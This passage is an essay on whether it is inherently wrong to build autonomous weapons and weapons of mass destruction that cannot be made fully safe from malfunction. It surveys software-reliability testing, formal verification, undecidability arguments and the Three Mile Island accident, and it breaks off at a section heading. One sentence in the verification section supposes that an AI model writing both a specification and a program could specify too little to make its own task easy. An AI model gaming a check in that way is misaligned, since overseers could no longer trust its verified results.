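# Is It Inherently Unethical to Build Autonomous and Mass-Destruction Weapons That Cannot Be Made Fully Safe from Malfunction?

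## The argument and the weapons it is about

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon of mass destruction can kill very large numbers of people in a single use, and the term usually covers nuclear, chemical and biological arms. One of many objections to both is that complex machines malfunction, nobody has found a way to prevent this entirely, and a malfunctioning weapon may kill people nobody meant to kill. Some engineers and ethicists conclude that nobody should build such weapons, however good the purpose or careful the builder.

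In steps, the argument runs:

1. No one can fully protect a complex system against malfunction.
2. A malfunction in an autonomous weapon or a weapon of mass destruction could kill many people, or the wrong people.
3. It is wrong to build something that may do that.
4. So building these weapons is wrong in itself.

The first two steps are factual and the third is moral. The argument also has an unstated premise, that the weapons in question are complex. Most are, but an anti-personnel mine is about as simple as a weapon can be, and it explodes when someone steps on it without anyone deciding at that moment to attack. The third step is too broad, because an airliner or a dam may also kill many people by malfunctioning. A defender of the argument has to explain what makes weapons different. One possible answer is that a weapon is meant to kill, so a single fault in its choice of target is enough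 to cause a death even when everything else works perfectly.

The argument has had several advocates. The software engineer David Parnas left an American missile-defence panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could ever trust the system's software. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents, wanted nuclear weapons abandoned. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), the ethicist Wendell Wallach argued against these weapons because they are unpredictable, and also claimed that offensive autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. The computer scientist William Fleischman has opposed lethal autonomous robots partly on grounds of software engineering practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked states for a treaty prohibiting "unpredictable" autonomous weapons. *10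 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped* (Jones 2021), written for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, lists unpredictability first.

### Possible, likely, certain

Step 1 claims only that malfunction is possible. Writers on the subject often slide from there to the stronger claim that it will happen. Wallach observes that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable, which makes failure possible in any machine, and later predicts that even a low-risk autonomous weapon will occasionally kill non-combatants. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), makes a similar move, from saying that no technology is fail-safe to saying that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly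 coupled system, one failure leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene.

The claims that a malfunction is possible, likely or certain need different evidence. A malfunction is possible if its chance is above zero. Calling it likely requires an estimate of that chance, a period of time and a number of weapons. Calling it certain given enough time also requires assuming that the yearly chance never falls towards zero. If a weapon has a 1% chance of a fatal malfunction each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century, and it approaches 100% over longer periods. But if engineers halve the yearly chance every year, starting from 1%, the total never reaches 2%. If the yearly chance stays at 1% but the owner scraps the weapon after ten years, the total is just under 10%. So "it will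 happen eventually" is partly a prediction about how long people will keep the weapons and whether they will improve them.

The conclusion is ambiguous in a similar way, since it could mean that building these weapons is wrong in itself or only that it is wrong at present. Acts that are wrong in themselves (*mala in se*), and not merely forbidden or harmful in some circumstances, stay wrong when circumstances improve. If building the weapons is only wrong at present, it may become acceptable once engineers bring the failure rate down. Measured failure rates can support only this weaker conclusion. To conclude from malfunction that building the weapons is wrong in itself, one has to show that some risk will always remain and that any risk, however small, is enough to condemn them.

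### Building, deploying, using

Step 3 is about building weapons, but most of the harm that step 2 describes comes later, after someone has deployed the weapon (put it in service, ready for activation) or used it (activated it against an enemy). How much this gap matters depends on the weapon. A nuclear warhead can scatter radioactive material, or at worst detonate, in storage or aboard an aircraft, so its owner runs a risk merely by having it. A small autonomous drone stored in a crate without its battery can't select targets, so if building it is wrong, it must be because of what the builder expects other people to do with it.

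Diplomats also distinguish between using these weapons and developing them. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a clause in the group's July 2026 draft that prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. This law, also called the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to spare civilians and limit harm to them. The ICRC also wants a wider clause that would forbid states to "develop and use" autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact. But as the group was finishing its text, the Turkish delegate said that nothing in it should affect states'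 freedom to pursue legitimate research, development and industrial activities, according to a United Nations transcript.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and as a malfunction

Autonomous weapons have no settled definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same gap in American policy. The best-known definitions are still similar. The ICRC (2026) defines them as weapons that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses almost identical wording. The ICRC adds a consequence that matters for the malfunction argument: the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, because sensors and a generalised profile of the target trigger the strike.

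Two kinds of system remain difficult to classify. The first is a weapon with an autonomous mode that the crew may or may not switch on. The chair of the UN expert group explained in 2026 that the group's working characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair added that a weapon sent after a whole category of target still falls under the characterisation if the system itself determines which objects within the category to attack. The second is software that is separate from any warhead. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the programs that combine sensor data, pick targets and decide when to strike should count as a weapon system in their own right. UNIDIR had warned ten years earlier that a definition covering only what happens from launch onward may be too narrow if computers have already shaped the choice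 of target.

In this argument, a malfunction is a system's failure to do what its designers and users intended, whether from a broken part, a software error, a bad design or an unforeseen situation. UNIDIR calls roughly this "failure", which it defines, in language from the 2012 version of the American directive, as "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an inability to perform as intended. UNIDIR treats "malfunction" as only one of many causes of failure, along with human error, coding errors, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals). Enemy interference counts as malfunction here, even though the enemy intends the result, because the weapon acts against the intentions of the people who built and launched it.

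An accident is a malfunction that causes unintended harm to people. Weapons are meant to harm people, so UNIDIR counts an event as an accident when an autonomous weapon harms people its users did not mean to harm, or harms people at a time or place they did not intend. A drone that crashes in an empty field has malfunctioned, but the crash is not an accident in this sense because it harms no one.

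The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had the stated aim of reducing, or in its words to "minimize", the "probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to what the US military calls an "unintended engagement". As the Federation of American Scientists quotes the directive, this is a use of force that damages persons or objects the operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Pentagon did not set out to eliminate such engagements, so it accepted something close to step 1 but drew a different conclusion.

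Debates about the safety of these weapons often include two other kinds of harm that are not malfunctions. One is deliberate misuse, in which the weapon does what its user wants, but the user wants something terrible. The ICRC warns that armed groups as well as states may acquire or modify autonomous weapons for such purposes, including terrorism. The other is unlawful use, such as when a commander with an ordinary military aim releases a weapon where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The weapon works as designed, but the decision to use it there is wrong. Perfect engineering would not prevent either kind of harm, so both can support a ban without supporting the malfunction argument.

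The line between an accident and unlawful use is not always clear. Wallach imagines a robot walking to a set of coordinates with explosives while the military outpost there is turned into a makeshift hospital. Every component works, and the robot blows up the wounded. On the definitions above, this is an accident because an unforeseen situation led to a result the users did not intend. If the commander had good reason to expect the change, it is also unlawful use.

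### Two routes to mass destruction

Autonomy and destructive power are separate properties. A nuclear missile is not autonomous if people choose its target and decide whether to launch it, while a drone that selects a single vehicle as its target is autonomous but not a weapon of mass destruction. The malfunction argument applies to weapons with either property, and most strongly to those with both.

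Wallach describes lethal autonomy as a set of features that engineers can add to many, if not all, weapon systems, and concludes that each system's risk depends largely on the munition it carries. He uses the standard formula that risk equals probability multiplied by consequences. With the same chance of error, a machine gun is far less risky than a nuclear warhead. Wallach would therefore prohibit autonomous ballistic missiles, and autonomous submarines able to launch nuclear weapons, even if states tolerated smaller autonomous arms.

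The other way autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction is through large numbers. Jones points out that an army cannot do twice the harm by buying twice as many guns, because it must also find twice as many soldiers to fire them. Autonomous drones remove that limit, since one person could in theory activate hundreds or thousands of them. For Jones, the defining feature of a weapon of mass destruction is that a single person can use it to cause many deaths directly, and a large enough swarm has that feature.

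Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian firm sells a module that locks a drone's guidance onto a target, with prices starting at $150. The firm says this adds 10% to 20% to the price of the drone, which implies roughly $900 to $1,650 for the complete aircraft. Ten thousand of them would cost $9 million to $17 million, less than the roughly $30 million the US Air Force hopes to pay for each of its new uncrewed jets. Control of large groups of drones is also advancing. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a single soldier controlling more than 200 drones.

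The case against the label starts from a 1948 definition by a United Nations commission, which listed atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. A swarm would have to qualify under that last clause. A nuclear explosion kills people across a wide area without having to locate them, whereas small drones kill a few people at a time, so ten thousand deaths would take thousands of aircraft that each arrive, find someone and detonate properly. Walls stop small charges, and shooting down half the swarm would save about half the victims. Jones's criterion is also too broad, since one person with a truck bomb can kill many people directly. Finally, governments might weaken the label's diplomatic value if they extended it to weapons that many armies are now buying.

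The critics have the stronger argument for swarms of a few hundred. But the 1948 test depends on a weapon's effect, so a swarm of a hundred thousand might meet it.

The malfunction argument depends less on the label than on whether the drones fail separately or together. Suppose each of a thousand drones has a 1% chance of mistaking a civilian for a target. If the errors are independent, about ten drones will go wrong, and the chance that all of them do is practically nil. If the errors come from one flaw in software that all the drones share, which engineers call a correlated failure, there is a 1% chance that all thousand go wrong at once. The average is ten in both cases, but only the second can produce a massacre by accident. A single nuclear warhead can cause one without other weapons failing at the same time.

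### Where existing systems fall

Missile defences such as the American Aegis system and Israel's Iron Dome come closest to being autonomous weapons that most people accept. They fire at incoming missiles, which carry no crew, and they must act quickly. Wallach, who favours a ban, would exempt them. A malfunction could still bring down a passing aircraft, but the payload is conventional and the number of deaths from any one error is limited.

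Loitering munitions carry a warhead, circle over an area and dive when a target appears. Only some are autonomous. Some send video to an operator who chooses what to hit, while Israel's Harpy homes in on radar signals by itself. Some cheaper one-way attack drones also select their own targets. According to Hindustan Times, these include the one that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

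With automatic final guidance, an operator finds and designates the target, and software steers the drone for the last seconds, holding its lock even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both Russia and Ukraine use it routinely. Because a person selected the target, such a drone falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, but it can still malfunction, for instance if the lock slips onto a different vehicle. It looks much the same from outside as a drone that selects its own targets. The airframe, camera and computer may also be identical, so investigators may be able to distinguish the two only by the software in the wreckage.

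Automated nuclear warning systems are not weapons by these definitions. Satellites, radars and computers scan for signs of an attack and report to people, who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. These systems matter to the argument because they inform that decision. UNIDIR describes nuclear warning and launch systems as a compromise between keeping arsenals safe and keeping them ready to fire at very short notice. A false alarm kills no one unless officers or political leaders act on it, but they may have only minutes to work out that it is false.

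## Whether a weapon's software can be proved safe

### Parnas and the "Star Wars" software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", needed computers to detect a Soviet attack, tell warheads from decoys, and aim weapons at thousands of objects within minutes. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays that Parnas submitted when he resigned from the programme's computing panel. They explain why he thought nobody could write this software and have good reason to trust it.

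Parnas began by contrasting software with most other engineering. Engineers describe bridges and amplifiers with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input always causes a small change in the output. A beam that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will also hold eleven. But a program that handles the inputs 10 and 12 correctly may crash on 11, because a single changed bit can send it down a different branch of its code. Testers therefore cannot assume that a program will work on inputs between the ones they have tried.

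Engineers also cannot test every case. Computer chips have huge numbers of states too, but they consist largely of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely. Software has little such repetition. Grey (1987), in *Making SDI Software Reliable Through Fault-Tolerant Techniques*, estimated that even simple guidance and navigation software has 10¹⁸ possible paths. Testing them all at one per microsecond would take more than 30,000 years.

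People nevertheless rely on large programs every day. Parnas attributed their reliability to trial and error, in which programmers release a program, watch it fail and repair it. Armed forces do the same. Programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to change software in the field, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. SDI's programmers could not have worked this way, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test the system, and a real one would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. The designers would also have had to guess which of their own sensors and computers would survive, and what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, which the enemy could change on the day. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change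 this.

His conclusion was narrower than the malfunction argument. He had worked on military software for years and wrote that his reasons were particular to this project, "not objections to weapons development in general". He also feared that a missile shield would malfunction and let warheads through, whereas the malfunction argument is about weapons that kill people nobody meant to kill. His reasons for distrusting the software apply to both kinds of failure, but these essays don't argue that it is wrong to build a weapon because nobody can trust its software.

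### McCarthy's reply, and what survives

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research who had also originated some of the main methods for proving programs correct, thought that SDI's critics were exaggerating their expertise to support a political cause. In an August draft, *Statement on SDI*, McCarthy (1985) wrote that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million lines of correct code. In a letter drafted a week earlier, McCarthy (1985) noted that an official study had estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million instructions, while AT&T's telephone-switching program had 50 million lines and, he said, had worked well from the moment the company turned it on. He argued that engineers could prove parts of the SDI program correct and test the whole in simulated battles more demanding than a real attack. By December he was also arguing that software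 had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had, though he admitted that some of his evidence was an impression from reading newspapers.

Later events undermined the telephone example. In December 1989 AT&T's technicians upgraded the software in its 114 long-distance switches. *All Circuits are Busy Now* recounts that they had tested the new code rigorously but missed a one-line bug in the part that helped a switch recover from a fault. On 15 January 1990 a recovering switch sent a burst of messages that shut down its neighbours, which did the same to others as they recovered. The network blocked more than 50 million calls in nine hours. *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990) reported that about half the calls dialled on the network failed to go through. This was a correlated failure, because every switch contained the same flaw.

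The collapse only partly refutes McCarthy. Before it, America's Bell telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, an excellent record for complex software, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). But engineers only learned how reliable the switches were after years of use, and a small change was enough to end that record.

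McCarthy was right that no theorem limits the length of a correct program, but in practice large programs usually contain errors. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. At those lower rates, the more than 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's code, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers the same labour-intensive process unfeasible for programs many times longer. Error counts are also a poor measure of danger. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

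Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, analyses a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which Parnas said that his argument did not depend on the program's length. His opponent Charles Seitz, another member of the SDI panel, replied that a well-chosen hierarchical design would make the software manageable. Bowyer simplifies the debate to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz answering "We can build it", and he judges that Parnas's technical argument went unrefuted. McCarthy's proposal to simulate battles did address testing, but a simulated attack contains only the decoys its designers have thought of. Unlike telephone callers, an attacker also has reason to change tactics to defeat the system.

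How much of this applies to other weapons depends on how often armies use them. Parnas's argument is strongest for a system that must work the first time in a war nobody has fought before, such as a missile shield or an automated response to nuclear attack. It is weaker for a cheap drone that an army flies every day and can reprogram between flights. The drone can become reliable in the way Parnas described, by trial and error, but its errors may kill people while its makers are still learning from them.

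### The arithmetic of testing

Even without trying every case, testers can use a sample of trials to put a limit on how often a weapon fails. If each trial has the same chance *p* of failure, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. When *p* is small, the answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

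For a small drone, this much testing would be expensive but plausible. A manufacturer that ran 10,000 trial engagements a day would finish in 300 days, provided it had people or instruments to check whether each target was the right one. Software changes are a bigger obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble. An army that updates its drones every month would replace each version before it had finished testing it.

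Systems whose failure would be catastrophic have to meet far stricter standards. In civil aviation, critical equipment must commonly have a chance of failure of about one in a billion per hour or per flight. In 1993 two teams worked out what it would take to demonstrate this by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, so even testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

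Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by calculating how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the program, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and little reason to expect a million. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must either watch the program run that long without failing or have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

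Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less over time, because the faults that show up often are fixed first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini found this in the testing of one military command-and-control system. To average 289 units of running time between failures, the system had to be tested for 22 times that long, and to average 1,054 units, it had to be tested for 70 times that long. Butler and Finelli applied the same reasoning to six experimental programs. Even on optimistic assumptions, finding just the last fault that kept each program from meeting the one-in-a-billion standard would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

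Another proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could make a very reliable system. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which this improved reliability much less than it would have if failures were independent. Teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely than usual to cause another to fail.

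Butler and Finelli identified an exception. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, demonstrating the same one-in-a-billion standard takes about 16 days. Flight control takes in ten or more inputs a second, so it doesn't qualify, and neither does a drone's camera or a nuclear early-warning radar. But a small program that only checks a warhead's arming code might. Faster computers have also made huge simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged this when they returned to the subject two decades later, but replied that there is then doubt about the test equipment and about whatever decides whether each answer is correct. They still held that, for some systems, no one can demonstrate before use that the requirements are met. They also denied having proposed a fixed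 numerical limit, since a protection system with a few lines of code and a national air-traffic network are very different to test.

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that in 1993 nobody knew how to convert it into a figure for another environment. Even in peacetime, testers overlook conditions they could easily have foreseen. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line.

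In war, the enemy chooses many of the inputs to a weapon's software. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in one test image out of a million, because of an unusual pattern of light and shade. An enemy who discovers the pattern can reproduce it wherever he wants the drone to strike, and the software will then fail there almost every time. The one-in-a-million rate is accurate only when the pattern occurs by chance.

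### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. It avoids the sampling problem of testing because it covers every input. Suppose a program may send a launch signal only while a separate arming switch is on. A tester can check whether this rule holds for many sequences of commands, but a verifier can prove from the program's code that every path to the launch instruction first checks that the switch is on.

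When Parnas wrote, the proofs he had seen covered well under 500 lines of code, and he thought it inconceivable that anyone could convincingly prove even a small portion of the SDI software correct. The best-known advance since then is the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions), the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code were correct. Later work made the assumption about the compiler unnecessary for some processors. The proof still doesn't cover physical faults in a chip.

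The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then tried the approach on military vehicles. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, engineers used the seL4 kernel to rebuild the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. During a flight in February 2017, attackers used malicious camera software and an infected USB stick against the aircraft. They took over some subsystems but could not affect its safe operation, because the kernel isolated the compromised programs from the rest. This is strong evidence that proofs can protect a real aircraft against a determined opponent. However, the engineers had not proved the whole helicopter correct, and isolating programs does not ensure that a weapon selects the right target.

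Designers also have to plan for proof from the start. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is feasible only if a system's design suits it, which usually means keeping the critical part small. Littlewood and Strigini predicted in 1993 that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they thought no such problems existed yet. The seL4 microkernel has arguably since provided at least one example.

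Artificial intelligence is now reducing the labour of verification. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in a verified form of the language Rust, and 27% in the proof language Lean. On the simpler task of adding the missing proof to an existing Dafny program, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs were short, but by 2026 AI systems were also writing long machine-checked proofs in research mathematics. The 20 person-years that seL4 required are no longer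 a good guide to how much labour verification needs.

When proofs become easier to produce, the specification remains the main difficulty. Parnas pointed out in 1985 that a program can perfectly satisfy a wrong or incomplete specification and still do something nobody wanted. Littlewood and Strigini made the related point that a proof is about a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the world. Language models can write specifications too, but somebody still has to judge whether a specification captures what people want. A model that writes both the specification and the program might also make its own task easy by specifying too little.

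### Can anyone specify a lawful target?

Some safety requirements for a weapon are easy to specify. Engineers can state, and in principle prove, that a drone's software never releases a munition when its navigation system reports a position outside a given area, after a given time, or once it has received an order to abort. Much of a nuclear warhead's safety depends on similar requirements, such as that its control software never completes the arming sequence without the correct codes.

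"Lawful target" is much harder to specify. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a legitimate target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The same building may therefore qualify one day and not the next. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a legitimate target, although his uniform looks the same. Attackers must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Nobody has yet translated these rules into conditions on camera pixels or radar echoes that a proof could use.

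Engineers can prove only conditional statements about a weapon, for example that it fires only if its recognition software classifies an object as a tank with a score above 0.99. Such a proof does not establish that the object is a tank, and experiments with trained image recognisers are more informative than proofs on that question. Bowyer describes a similar gap in a dispute over American missile-defence software that the contractor TRW had written to tell warheads from decoys. A review team concluded that the programs were well designed and worked properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about the warheads and decoys an enemy would use.

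The gap between a weapon's specification and what its users want is narrowest when a physical measurement nearly settles whether something is a target. An object heading for a warship at three times the speed of sound is almost certainly not an airliner, so a naval missile defence can use a specification close to what its crew wants. No measurement is nearly as decisive for a weapon that targets people. A proof can help confine such a weapon to a place and a time, but it does not cover the decision about whom to attack.

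### The undecidability argument

Some critics go further and argue that mathematics rules out software that always makes the right choice. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give the example of an engineer with a criminal past who installs software that controls a set of railway points. She may have hidden an instruction in it that will one day send a train into a group of workmen. She hands over the complete source code, and a robot must keep her in custody if the code can ever do this and release her if it cannot. The robot has all the information that determines which choice is right, but Englert and colleagues prove that no program can always find the right one.

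Their starting point is Alan Turing's result of 1936 about the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program *A* could always answer this question correctly.
2. Use it to build another program, *D*, which takes the text of any program and asks *A* whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input.
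3. If *A* answers yes, *D* goes into an endless loop. If *A* answers no, *D* stops.
4. Now give *D* its own text. If *D* stops, *A* must have answered that it stops, and in that case *D* loops for ever. If *D* never stops, *A* must have answered no, and in that case *D* stops.
5. Both cases are contradictory, so *A* cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues take any program *B* with an input *y* and construct a new program that accepts an input of length *n*, simulates the first *n* steps of *B* running on *y*, and carries out a certain instruction only if *B* stops within those steps. The new program always finishes quickly, but some input will trigger the instruction if, and only if, *B* eventually stops. A robot that could always tell whether the instruction will ever run could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The instruction might send a train down the wrong track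 or fire a weapon. In the military example, a drone must inspect the software of self-driving convoys and attack only those that terrorists have sabotaged.

The mathematics is sound, but it concerns a machine that must judge every possible program, and it doesn't prevent a proof about a particular one. For instance, a program with no loops or backward jumps always stops, and a program with no instruction to fire never fires. An army buying a weapon is in a better position than the robot because it can refuse whatever it cannot verify. If it accepts only software that the supplier delivers with a proof, it will reject some safe programs but will not accept one that violates the specification, assuming that the proof checker works. This is like keeping some innocent engineers in custody in the railway story, except that rejecting a safe program does it no injustice.

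Englert and colleagues make most of this reply themselves. They grant that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and one of their recommendations is that manufacturers be legally required to provide computer-checkable proofs. They still think it would be best never to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Among other things, they worry that a government might excuse a massacre by citing the theorem, as if mathematics had made that particular error unavoidable.

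Turing's theorem also applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so an inspector with enough time could follow a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state and began to repeat. Most programs have far too many states for this to work in practice. This is the serious obstacle Parnas described, and engineers can reduce it by making programs smaller.

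### Stronger claims from 2025

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five mathematical arguments that nobody can make highly capable AI safe. The paper is about AI in general, but if the arguments were sound, they would apply to any weapon controlled by an advanced trained system.

Yao claims that the safe settings of a neural network have zero volume among all possible settings, so training will almost never find them. A counterexample shows that this cannot be right as stated. Suppose a weapon fires only when a network's score is above zero, and the network scores −10 for every image the camera can produce. If all the network's settings change very slightly, the score moves a little but stays below zero, so the network is surrounded by other safe ones and together they fill a volume. This network is useless as a weapon, but the same reasoning covers any network that keeps some margin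 of safety on every input. Yao's proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe settings, which may well have zero volume even if the safe settings do not. Yao's own experiment also counts against the claim. Of 50,000 simple decision rules chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard rate below the 1% threshold. That share is small but not zero, and engineers do not choose their software at random.

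Yao's second argument is that deciding whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that one counterexample is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but nobody knows a fast method for confirming safety in every case. This is a worst-case result about all systems of a certain kind, so the reply to Englert and colleagues applies again. Yao anticipates the objection and answers that a powerful AI will seek out the worst cases, so good average performance provides little assurance. In war, an enemy searches for them as well, which is a good reason to distrust testing. But a successful proof covers every input, including the worst ones an enemy could choose, and the designer is free to pick a program for which the proof is manageable. Guy Katz and colleagues did something like this in 2017, when they proved specific properties of small neural networks for avoiding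 collisions between aircraft.

The statistical argument is sounder. A system needs on the order of a million real cases to learn from experience how to avoid a disaster that happens once in a million cases, and the same arithmetic applies to testing. This limits what developers can teach a system with real examples alone, but they can also write some rules directly or generate rare cases in simulation. Yao's remaining two arguments are that safety rules contain more information than a network can store, and that training for capability tends to undo safety. Yao supports both mainly with informal reasoning about the nature of rules and training, so they are closer to conjectures than proofs.

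The paper's most useful observation for the debate about weapons, which needs no theorem, is that developers turn to machine learning when they cannot write down all the rules for a task, which leaves a verifier with nothing to check the result against. Yao's inference that perfect safety is logically impossible for such systems is too strong, since people can often state one crucial prohibition without being able to describe the whole task. But the observation does explain why it is hard to prove that a weapon will attack only lawful targets, because armies would train a recogniser on examples precisely where no exact definition exists. Yao also accepts that verification can remain feasible if developers deliberately limit what a system is able to do. Such a weapon might attack only radars that transmit on listed frequencies, inside a marked stretch of sea, for two hours after launch. Its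 owners could prove a good deal about it, but they would lose most of what makes autonomous weapons attractive to them.

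## Theories of why complex systems have accidents

### Three Mile Island

Engineers usually test or verify one component at a time, but some accidents come from how components affect one another. Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after studying the 28 March 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

The reactor had two separate loops of water. Pressurised water in the first carried heat away from the core. In the steam generators it passed this heat to the second loop, whose water boiled and drove a turbine. The accident began in the second loop:

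1. Workers were clearing a clogged pipe in the machines that purify the second loop's water. A faulty valve had probably let water leak into the compressed-air lines that control these machines, and their valves closed. Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The same leak had occurred at least twice before.
2. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve on each of their two pipes blocked the water. Workers had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and may have forgotten to reopen them. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing the closed valves. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights.
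3. The first loop's water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. The reactor shut itself down after eight seconds, although its fuel went on producing some heat. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.
4. A control-room light showed that the electric power holding the relief valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.
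5. After two minutes, two more emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and the operators' training had taught them not to let this tank fill up. They shut down one pump and reduced the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that no instrument measured the depth of water over the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser. But steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into that tank, so its level stayed high while the water over the core boiled away. More than half of the core melted, although the small release of radiation had no detectable health effects.

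The operators could have coped with any one of these faults. They could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but the misleading light gave them no reason to. The blocked emergency water made little difference to the outcome, because someone opened the valves after eight minutes, but it distracted the operators while a hundred alarms were going off. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* (2001) counted four failures, three of which had happened before. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), from the week after the accident, listed six.

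### Complexity and coupling

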